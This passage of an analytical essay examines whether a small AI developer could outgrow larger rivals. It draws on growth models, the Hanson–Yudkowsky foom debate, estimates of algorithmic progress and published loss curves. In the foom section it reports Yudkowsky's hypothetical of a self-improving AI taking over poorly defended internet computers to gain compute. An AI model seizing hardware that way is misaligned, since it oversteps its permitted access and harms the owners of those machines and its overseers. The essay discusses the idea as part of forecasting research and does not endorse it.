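The small developer could also make up for its shortage of chips if its research were four times as productive for the same effort. Even if its ideas never got harder to find (β = 0), its curve would still reach infinity later than its rival's, after 5.1 years rather than 3.9.

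The remaining factor is access to the leader's results. A follower that can copy every method after six months is never more than six months behind in software, however few chips it has. But it still has fewer chips to run that software on, and while growth is accelerating, a six-month delay leaves a larger and larger gap in capability.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to whole economies, so "small" here refers to the size of a country's economy. Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could eventually produce more than 99% of global output without attacking anyone.

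The US economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and that ratio would stay the same if both grew exponentially at the same rate. But AI and robots would let a country turn output into more labour, which produces more output. Davidson thinks growth would then accelerate, though he notes that most economists don't expect this. In his model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so Britain would at first grow at an eighth of the American rate. By the time US output reached infinity in the model, Britain's would have grown by 14%.

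Trade can keep the largest economy from outgrowing the rest. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries traded freely with each other, they would form an economy three times as large, which would grow faster. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the US could reach that share by leading in AI, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The US and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

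The leader would also lose some foreign suppliers, and no country can make advanced chips by itself. Davidson imagines a break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that had more than half of the total would keep that majority, and if its economy doubled at least once a year, it would soon recover.

Davidson is more worried about copying. Countries behind the frontier have often grown faster than the leader, as Japan and China did, because they could adopt technology that others had invented. DeepSeek-R1 built on American training techniques, and OpenAI made its first reasoning model, o1, easier to reproduce merely by announcing it with a graph of performance against computing time. To prevent copying, a government would have to stop its own companies from selling abroad, which would be profitable because most of the world's workers and factories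 are there. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading, and he doesn't know whether it would make that effort. He thinks the most likely form would be the US and its allies extending their export controls on AI chips.

Critics replied that copying would be too slow to matter. If AI lets the leader advance at 100 times the normal pace, engineers elsewhere still need months to take a product apart and work out how to make it, and by then the product is obsolete. Davidson answered that the copiers would have AI too, and that AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing. The dispute therefore depended on how good the followers' AI would be. Davidson estimated that in a very fast scenario a six-month lag could leave followers with a millionth of the leader's effective compute,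 and he accepted that copying might then fail. But software progress has to level off eventually, and if it takes many more years to build robots and factories, the followers have time to catch up.

The critics also expected secrets to become safer, because once AI systems do the research, few people would know anything worth leaking and spies would have nobody to recruit. Davidson agreed about the spies, but suspected that companies reveal more through what they sell and publish than through spies.

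On trade, Davidson pointed to ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the machines that print advanced chips. ASML could turn down a bad offer from the leader and wait six months for the runner-up. The critics thought a leader with far better AI would get around this, perhaps by buying from ASML's suppliers. Davidson expected that to delay the leader by many months. A separate objection, made before his essay, was that both sides gain from trade. A country that grows by trading can't grow much faster than its partners once it makes up a large part of the world economy, and a country that doesn't trade is at a serious disadvantage.

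### From countries to companies

The argument about copying applies almost unchanged to AI developers, and so does the condition about owning more than half, if the followers share their methods. If a leader with 30% of the world's research compute kept its discoveries to itself, and the developers with the other 70% worked as one project, their software would improve about 1.7 times as fast as the leader's (again with λ at 0.6). Rival companies rarely cooperate that well, though they share some of their methods by publishing papers and releasing models.

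Companies differ from countries in other ways. A company can decide what to sell more easily than a government can, so Forethought expects it to leak less knowledge to rivals. But it needs revenue from customers to pay for its chips, and rivals can learn from whatever it sells. Its resources are also much less fixed than those of a country like Britain, because investors can give a promising developer ten times the compute within a year or two.

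In Davidson's scenario for a single company, the first developer to automate its research makes rapid progress, demonstrates a far better product and uses the resulting investment to buy most of the world's AI chips. This would turn a temporary software lead into a lasting hardware lead. Outgrowing the rest of the world would be harder. Davidson supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. Its capital would then have to double every month to overtake the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. He had estimated a doubling time of about a year for the period just after AI matches people at most work, but later thought that the software available by then might allow much faster growth. He still considers it unlikely that one company would outgrow the rest of the world.

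### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

An older debate was about a much smaller competitor, a single project with a few people and ordinary computers, against everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about it in late 2008, along with some later exchanges. "Foom" is their word for an AI rapidly improving itself until it is far ahead of everything else.

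Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to develop a set of tools that help improve each other and to keep the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor, then gave a real example. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was years ahead of everyone and used its own inventions, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson attributes this to good tools needing thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

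Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was missing its most important link, because better software did not give Engelbart's team better brains. An AI that could redesign itself would improve the thing that does the inventing, and each gain would make the next one easier. Such a system would get nowhere below some threshold, but its progress would explode above it. This is close to the condition that r exceed 1. Hanson summed up the case as "a system with a faster growth rate eventually wins", however far behind it starts. That is mathematically true, but winning can take 2.1 years or 12.6 years.

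Hanson replied that economies are full of loops in which one thing speeds up another, and that with diminishing returns these loops usually add up to ordinary exponential growth. He understood Yudkowsky to be predicting about sixty doublings of capability in a week. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that it might take years to reach the threshold and that an explosion lasting two years would be enough for his argument. Hanson answered that the rest of the world might notice such an explosion after one year.

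They also disagreed about whether a project's improvements would benefit only that project. Yudkowsky observed that AI programs of the time had separate designs and could use almost nothing that other programs had learned, so he thought the "compound interest" on an improvement would go to whoever made it. Hanson expected standards to emerge, as they do in most technologies, and thought that people who start from scratch rarely beat groups that pool their improvements.

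If a project does 1% of the world's AI research and works alone while everyone else shares results, it gives up 99% of the research input. In the growth equation with λ at 0.6, its progress would be about 16 times slower than the community's, and it would need ideas 16 times as productive to keep up. In 2011, after debating Yudkowsky in person, Hanson wrote that the key issue was how "chunky" the undiscovered insights are. A small team could get that factor of 16 from a few huge insights, but not from many little ones. He thought the history of innovation pointed strongly to little ones. Yudkowsky's best evidence was the human brain, which is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's but can do vastly more.

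Yudkowsky allowed that a project short of compute could get more. An AI that was improving too slowly to matter might rent a bigger cloud or take over poorly defended computers on the internet. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile until it goes critical. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made the AI only ten times as fast, each later improvement would apply to far more hardware.

Yudkowsky and Hanson have both turned out to be partly right. In the comments on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on their predictions, one reader says Yudkowsky was right about sharing, because developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing old ones, and Hanson was right that an AI would need a great deal of human-made content. Neither man stressed the change since 2008 that matters most to a small developer, which is that the best models now come from enormous training runs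 that a handful of people with ordinary computers could not afford. The project most likely to start an intelligence explosion is therefore already large, at least in compute, though it could still have a small staff.

### Does headcount matter?

To separate the effects of people and compute, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) describes three hypothetical companies that use the same total compute, measured in years of use of one H100 chip.

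| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company after rapid hiring | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

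NormalCorp is a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company once it has 200,000 AI researchers that each work 50 times as fast as a person. SlowCorp, included to test our intuitions, has only a week to work, while NormalCorp has a year. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. If NormalCorp achieves ten times as much as SlowCorp, they argue, AutomatedCorp should achieve at least ten times as much as NormalCorp. Their best guess is a 20-fold speedup.

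The step up involves 50 times as many workers and the step down only a fifth as many, which is meant to allow for the parallelisation penalty. Greenblatt and Lifland also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do. To them, a human AI company would look like AutomatedCorp, and they might doubt that it could get much more done than they do with the same chips. They would be wrong, so we should be wary of assuming that extra speed stops helping at exactly the human level.

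Losing something essential can do far more harm than gaining more of it does good. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of wheat. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows very little, but one with a hundred times as much does not grow much more than usual. In the formula for research input, the size of this asymmetry depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Suppose one researcher working 50 times as fast counts as 50 researchers, differences in quality are ignored, labour and compute have equal weights, and λ is 0.6. If σ is 1, SlowCorp is about 5 times slower than NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp is about 10 times faster. If σ is 0.5, SlowCorp is 18 times slower, but AutomatedCorp is only 1.5 times faster. A tenfold slowdown at SlowCorp is plausible under either value of σ, so we can't use it to work out which value is right.

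Greenblatt and Lifland reply that compute for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without researchers becoming a hard limit, so extra compute or labour must stay useful across more than a narrow range of proportions. A commenter on *Slow corporations* objected that the number of near-frontier experiments, which may be what matters, had not grown that much. One answer is that AutomatedCorp could develop methods for training runs a thousand times smaller than the largest it could do, and run many experiments close to that smaller size. This would set it back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which is tolerable if progress is 20 times faster.

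Another commenter raised what seems to be the best objection. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, while NormalCorp has 2,500. Nobody knows how to do research with so many chips per person, so a SlowCorp that appeared tomorrow would struggle. If the whole field had developed with that ratio, it would have automated much more of its experimentation, and SlowCorp would do better. Part of the imagined tenfold loss therefore comes from the suddenness of the change, and that part is not evidence about AutomatedCorp, which has 50 years to adapt. A 10- to 20-fold speedup is possible, but the thought experiment supports it only if one already believes that labour can largely make up for compute.

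Whatever the speedup, automation makes a shortage of chips hurt more than a shortage of staff. If two developers have the same chips but one has 4,000 researchers and the other has 400, then with σ = 1 and the same weights as before, the smaller staff makes progress about half as fast while people do the research. Once each company runs 200,000 AI researchers at 50 times human speed, it has the equivalent of ten million people, and the difference of 3,600 human researchers hardly matters unless some part of the job still needs a person.

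Suppose instead that the two companies have equal staffs, but one has a tenth of the chips. While people do the research, that company also moves about half as fast as its rival, because it can run only a tenth of the experiments. Once research is automated, it still has that limit and can also run only a tenth as many AI researchers, so its pace falls to a quarter of its rival's.

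## Statistical estimates of algorithmic progress

Outsiders cannot measure a developer's software efficiency directly, because leading developers keep most of their methods secret, and usually the size of their training runs too. Researchers instead infer it from released models. They record each model's capability, training compute and release date, fit a curve to these data, and use it to estimate how much less compute a given capability takes each year.

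Newer models usually have both better methods and more compute, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The curve fits almost equally well whether most of the improvement is attributed to methods or to compute.

Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues made the best-known early estimate in 2024. They gathered over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. They focused on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The estimate therefore leaves out gains from later stages, and its data end before the first reasoning models.

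### The sixfold estimate

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on tasks instead. They fitted the logistic formula behind ECI to 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On the resulting scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best score rises by about 0.55 a year. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

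$$C = k \log F + b$$

Here log is the natural logarithm, k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. A model with a higher b reaches the same capability with less compute.

To keep k and b apart, Ho and colleagues looked for models that share a training recipe and differ only in size. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta and with four models each: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Within a family b is constant, so the slope of capability against log compute gives k, which averages 0.168. Once k is known, each model's b follows from its score and its compute. Among the models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

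$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

By this estimate, methods and data produced slightly over half of the yearly rise of 0.55. The rest would require training compute to grow about 4.5-fold each year, which is close to the fivefold growth in Epoch AI's data.

The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because of k. Each family gives a different answer:

| Family used for k | k | Yearly saving, most capable models (95% interval) | Yearly saving, most efficient models (95% interval) |
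|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× (2–10) | 8× (6–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1–10) | 4× (3–6) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7–50) | 30× (20–40) |

A small change in k has large effects because k is in the exponent. To reach GPT-5's score with GPT-4's methods, OpenAI would have needed about 190 times GPT-4's compute if k is 0.20, about 520 times if it is 0.168, and about 6,300 times if it is 0.12. When k is lower, compute helps less, so more of the actual improvement must have come from better methods. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 has such a low slope. They distrust it but found no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range runs from no progress to 50-fold a year.

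The last column of the table covers the models with the highest b at each date, whether or not they were the most capable. The central estimate for these models is about ninefold a year. A small developer could have the highest b without having the most capable model, by getting more capability from each FLOP than anyone else.

### Threefold a year from prices

*The Price of Progress* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, November 2025) tracks the price of running a model of a given quality. It uses open models to keep changes in competition from distorting the figures, and divides out the falling price of hardware. The remaining efficiency gain is about threefold a year.

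Gundlach's figure concerns the compute needed to run a model, while the 2.8-fold figure from 2024 concerns the compute needed to train one, so the first does not confirm the second. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. As the largest models improve, so do the small models trained on their outputs, and eventually a small model reaches a quality that used to require a large one. If Byrnes is right, running costs could fall threefold a year while the cost of training the original large models falls much faster or much more slowly.

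Running costs still matter for compounding, because they determine how many AI researchers a developer's chips can run.

### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing model's capability. Frontier progress is the improvement in what the best methods can do at the largest scale anyone trains at. Catch-up progress can be measured using only released models, but frontier progress is harder to measure because it involves a comparison with models nobody built, which would use last year's methods at this year's scale.

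One estimate of catch-up progress uses models released between March 2023 and September 2025. It measures capability with the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score of 5, 10, 15 and so on, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. An average that weights the better-documented scores more heavily gives a 57-fold fall, or a halving every two months.

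Excluding Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 has little effect on the estimates. The weighted average falls to 44-fold and the median stays at 16-fold. A critic had argued that these two inefficient models drove the result, because both companies used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods. A line that starts from such a model drops steeply as soon as any competent developer reaches the same score, so it is weak evidence of how fast one could catch up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. The objection is sensible, but the critic withdrew the claim that the two models were the main cause.

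The spread between the lines is a more serious problem. At a score of 50 the compute needed fell about twofold a year, and at 45 it fell about 30,000-fold. With so few models on each line (two and six for these scores), one odd model can tilt it a long way. There are also reasons to think that the estimate is too high:

- Developers increasingly tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time.
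- Reasoning models use more compute when they answer, so part of the cost has moved from training to running.
- The training compute of a distilled model leaves out the compute that went into its teacher.

Even so, the critic expected the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, to fall about 13-fold within a year. The two sides disagreed more about how much of the catch-up on benchmarks is real than about how fast it happens. A rate above threefold seems likely, and the median of 16-fold is a better guide than 60-fold because outliers affect it less.

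Catching up is easier than leading because a follower can distil the leader's model or use it to generate training data. The follower also knows that the goal is reachable, and often roughly how to reach it. A leader has none of this help, and may also get diminishing returns from each extra FLOP.

The catch-up rate determines how long a developer with less compute has to wait to match a record. Suppose its largest training run is always a tenth of the size of the run that set the record. It can match that record after 25 months if the catch-up rate is threefold a year, 15 months at sixfold, 10 at 16-fold, and 7 at 60-fold. With a hundredth of the compute, each wait doubles. No catch-up rate can take a follower past the leader, because the savings from distillation and imitation exist only for capabilities that someone else has already reached. To overtake a larger rival, a small developer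 needs faster frontier progress.

### What counts as algorithmic

The statistical method counts any improvement that compute does not explain as algorithmic progress. Byrnes, who describes himself as far from an expert on training language models, tries to break down this remainder and concludes that little of it comes from better learning algorithms.

He accepts that the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, was a huge advance on the design it replaced in 2017 and 2018. He thinks better learning algorithms have since improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten in total, or about 30% a year. He credits mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, with a factor of two or three. Five smaller changes together add a factor of less than 1.5, and he allows another factor of two for tricks that his main source did not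 cover.

Byrnes puts the rest in other categories. One is making training code run faster on particular chips, but these gains are limited because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip. Another is better training data, which companies buy or generate. Another is the new abilities that models gained from reasoning and training on human feedback, which he considers important but hard to express as a saving in compute. He thinks the eight-month halving time mostly reflects the one-time switch to Transformers, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. If so, developers could appear to make steady algorithmic progress just by training larger Transformers.

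Byrnes also suspects double counting. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed that algorithmic progress yielded about a fourfold gain each year, which would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes gives an example of how a company might reach such a figure. Suppose it uses its chips at 60% of their capacity, then buys more and finds that the larger network achieves only 40%, until its engineers get it back to 60%. The company could record this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but efficiency has only returned to its earlier level, and the extra chips are already counted in the figures for compute.

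As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small language model from the researcher Andrej Karpathy. It costs $73 to train and matches GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 for about $43,000. Byrnes splits that 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for optimisations and 8 for better data. Excluding hardware, the saving is 100-fold over seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. Excluding data as well, it is only 1.4-fold a year. Byrnes chose the factors to fit the total, so they illustrate his view but are not evidence for it. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, and the savings may be smaller at that size than in large models.

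The usual definition of algorithmic progress includes data, so Byrnes's argument changes the explanation for that progress more than its rate. The explanation still matters to a small developer. Karpathy could download the carefully filtered text used to train nanochat, but leading companies spend billions of dollars a year on data from human experts and keep it private. If data is the main source of progress, a few brilliant researchers without much money have less of a chance than the term "algorithmic progress" implies.

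### The growth of effective compute

If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 30-fold a year, doubling about every two and a half months. With the older efficiency rate of 2.8-fold, effective compute grows 14-fold a year, and with the ninefold rate for the most efficient models, it grows 45-fold.

Multiplying the two rates assumes they are independent. Savings measured on this year's models must hold for next year's larger ones, although some methods save more in large training runs. The same improvement must also not be counted in both rates, as it would be in Byrnes's example of the chips. The product describes the frontier of the industry, where compute has grown fivefold a year. A developer with the same methods but a fixed amount of compute gets only the sixfold gain, and falls behind the frontier by a factor of five every year.

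One can also estimate the product without separating its two parts. In the equation of Ho and colleagues, a capability gain of 0.55 a year is equivalent to multiplying compute by e<sup>0.55/k</sup> each year, or by 26 with their average k. This estimate is less sensitive than either part to errors about how much compute companies used, because if a company trained with less compute than outsiders believed, its methods must have been better by the same factor. The estimate still depends on the slope k, however, and ranges from 16-fold with the slope from Llama 2 to 98-fold with the slope from Llama 3.1.

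### OpenAI's loss curve

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released internal data relevant to these estimates. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wanted developers to have a common measure for deciding when to slow down.

Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token (a word or part of a word) in a test document, so lower is better (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 and an unreleased model from November 0.732. The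 typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct token thus rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 48% for the unreleased model.

Nearly all of the fall in pretraining loss since GPT-4 happened in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain's 2026 analysis for METR, fitted two joined lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

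The sevenfold acceleration could be a sign of AI speeding up AI research, but *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so when it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused compute all at once. The longer trend fits this account fairly well. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by about 0.04 a year, which is only twice the early rate, though a twofold acceleration would still be worth explaining.

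Part of the bend may also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the scores, and that the test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the bend but does not rule it out. The worst gap for estimating algorithmic progress, which Raschka mentions, is that OpenAI plotted loss against dates rather than training compute. Without the compute figures, outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall in loss came from better methods and how much from larger runs.

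### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists values for both companies, along with scores on Anthropic's in-house version of ECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
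|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Claude model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies measured loss on different test data, so their losses can't be compared. Within each company, loss is a poor guide to capability. OpenAI's o3 has almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 22 points higher, mostly because of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but a much lower score. Any estimate of algorithmic progress based on pretraining alone, including the 2024 estimate, misses such gains.

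Anthropic's loss has also been falling faster, but the acceleration is smaller than OpenAI's. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. From April to November 2026 it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or 0.043 a year. That is 2.4 times as fast, which probably overstates the change because the last point is an internal model that customers don't have yet. If AI assistance were the main cause of OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration, one would expect Anthropic's to be closer to sevenfold, because its staff also rely heavily on AI. The difference supports gw's explanation.

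Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders tend to overestimate the company's training compute. Most of the Claude models from 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and many took considerably less. This figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Outside estimates put GPT-4.5, from early 2025, at about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Kaplan explains this by arguing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a single run.

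Anthropic's claim that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP leaves room for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who makes detailed estimates of training runs, suggests that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded that figure. The models below it would then include several versions of the mid-sized Opus. The claim also supports Anthropic's policy position, since laws in California and New York use 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as their threshold and the company wants a lower one. But a lower threshold would bring more of its own models under regulation, and as IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the figure helps competitors. It therefore seems unlikely that Anthropic would invent the figure.

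If outsiders have overestimated training compute, they have underestimated algorithmic quality. Nesov considers a fourfold overestimate for one series of Claude models. In the equation of Ho and colleagues, cutting a model's assumed compute to a quarter raises its estimated algorithmic quality, b, by 0.23, or about nine months of progress at their rate. The estimated yearly rate would rise only if the overestimates have grown over time. That is plausible, since companies used to disclose more about their training, but there is too little published data to check it.

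Companies can make a better estimate themselves because they can train small models with last year's methods and extrapolate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses how companies make this estimate and gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a new model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and works out that last year's methods would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> for the same performance, so its methods have become about three times as efficient. Davidson suspects that rumours of tenfold gains per year inside AI companies come from calculations like this. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic included such an estimate with its loss curve.

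### The cost of entry

A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP costs about $140 million, assuming an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. A year later, a developer could match the result for about $9 million if catch-up progress is 16-fold a year, or for about $23 million if it is sixfold. Cheaper hardware would reduce both figures further. So a developer with much less money can afford to match last year's frontier models, provided that it can learn the methods or work them out.

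Doing the research is far more expensive. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on computing power and related infrastructure between July and September 2026. At that rate, a year's spending would pay for almost 300 training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Some of this goes to serving customers, but Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. Compute spending has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The cost of matching a given model is therefore falling while the leading developers spend more on finding the next improvement.

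The cost for a newcomer to train a frontier model depends mostly on how much of the leaders' knowledge is secret. A newcomer that knows all of their methods can train a similar model for about $140 million. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a newcomer whose methods are one year behind needs six times the compute, or about $830 million, and one whose methods are two years behind needs about $5 billion. The last two figures assume that the older methods still work at that scale. A leak or a published paper could eliminate most of the extra cost.

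backslashN worries about exactly this. Some proposals for international agreements on AI rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, and they work less well if a frontier model needs only a modest one. Nesov's answer is that new methods lower the bar by a limited amount. Suppose Fable 5 took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the methods discovered since then save a factor of three. A newcomer with all of those methods would still need 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to match Fable 5, and more to match Fable 5.2.

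McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. Competition between developers would then depend less and less on the size of their largest runs and more on how much compute they have for experiments. A small developer is at a greater disadvantage in experiment compute, because it can copy a finished method but not the thousands of experiments that will lead to the next one.

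## Training experiments: which gains need large compute

Data on released models cannot show which innovations saved the compute, or whether a developer with small training runs would have saved as much. Experiments can. A researcher trains one model with a given method and another without it, and works out how much extra training compute the second needs to perform as well as the first. That ratio is the method's compute multiplier. Repeating the comparison at several sizes shows whether the multiplier stays the same. If it grows with the size of the training run, the method is a scale-dependent innovation, and a developer with little compute gains less from it. ("Small" in this section always means short of compute, whether for training runs or for experiments.)

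Researchers usually measure performance by loss on text that the model has not seen, and fit a curve of this form:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here C is training compute and E is a floor that no model can get below, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A and α depend on the method. If a new method changes only A, its multiplier is the same at every scale. If it also raises α, the multiplier m grows with the compute C of the new model:

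$$m(C) \propto C^{\,\alpha_{\text{new}}/\alpha_{\text{old}}\,-\,1}$$

### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the sources of the progress that the 2024 statistical estimate had measured, a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They started with ablation experiments, which remove or replace one component of a model at a time. Their test model was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. (The full GPT-2 had 1.5 billion.)

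The largest gain from any single component was only 1.87-fold, from changing where the network rescales its internal numbers. A modern optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, gave 1.67-fold, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44-fold. The gains also overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues put four older components back at once, multiplying the separate effects predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but their fitted curves gave only 1.33-fold and individual training runs gave 2.7-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T, which would make the modern engine seem more important than it is.

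Next they trained three designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters: a modern Transformer, a "retro" Transformer with the four older components, and an LSTM, the design that Transformers replaced. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro one, and 0.067 for the LSTM. The newer components therefore help about equally at every scale, but by the formula above, the modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. Within the range of the experiments, that advantage rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold.

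The other scale-dependent change was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022 a DeepMind team found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, and trained a model called Chinchilla that way. Gundlach and colleagues used DeepMind's published formula to calculate how much less efficient the older rule is, a gap that grows with scale.

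The following breakdown extends these results to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

| Change | Compute multiplier | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better division between model and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
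| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary of the first version of their paper, gives 91% for the compute frontier of 2025. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained and may come from better data and many small improvements. For a model trained with only 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, progress over the whole period might have been 20-fold, a smaller gain than cheaper chips would have brought in a decade of Moore's law.

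The total of 3,360 is uncertain because it relies on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformers in the experiments needed roughly 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, and the 2023 figure extends the curves by a factor of about 65,000. If the gap between the Transformer's exponent and the LSTM's were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Few people have studied how to tune LSTMs at different sizes, and better tuning might narrow the gap. The finding that scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain is more certain, because it holds at both ends of that range. But the study stops in 2023, so it doesn't show whether the innovations behind reasoning models follow the same pattern.

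### Progress compared with what?

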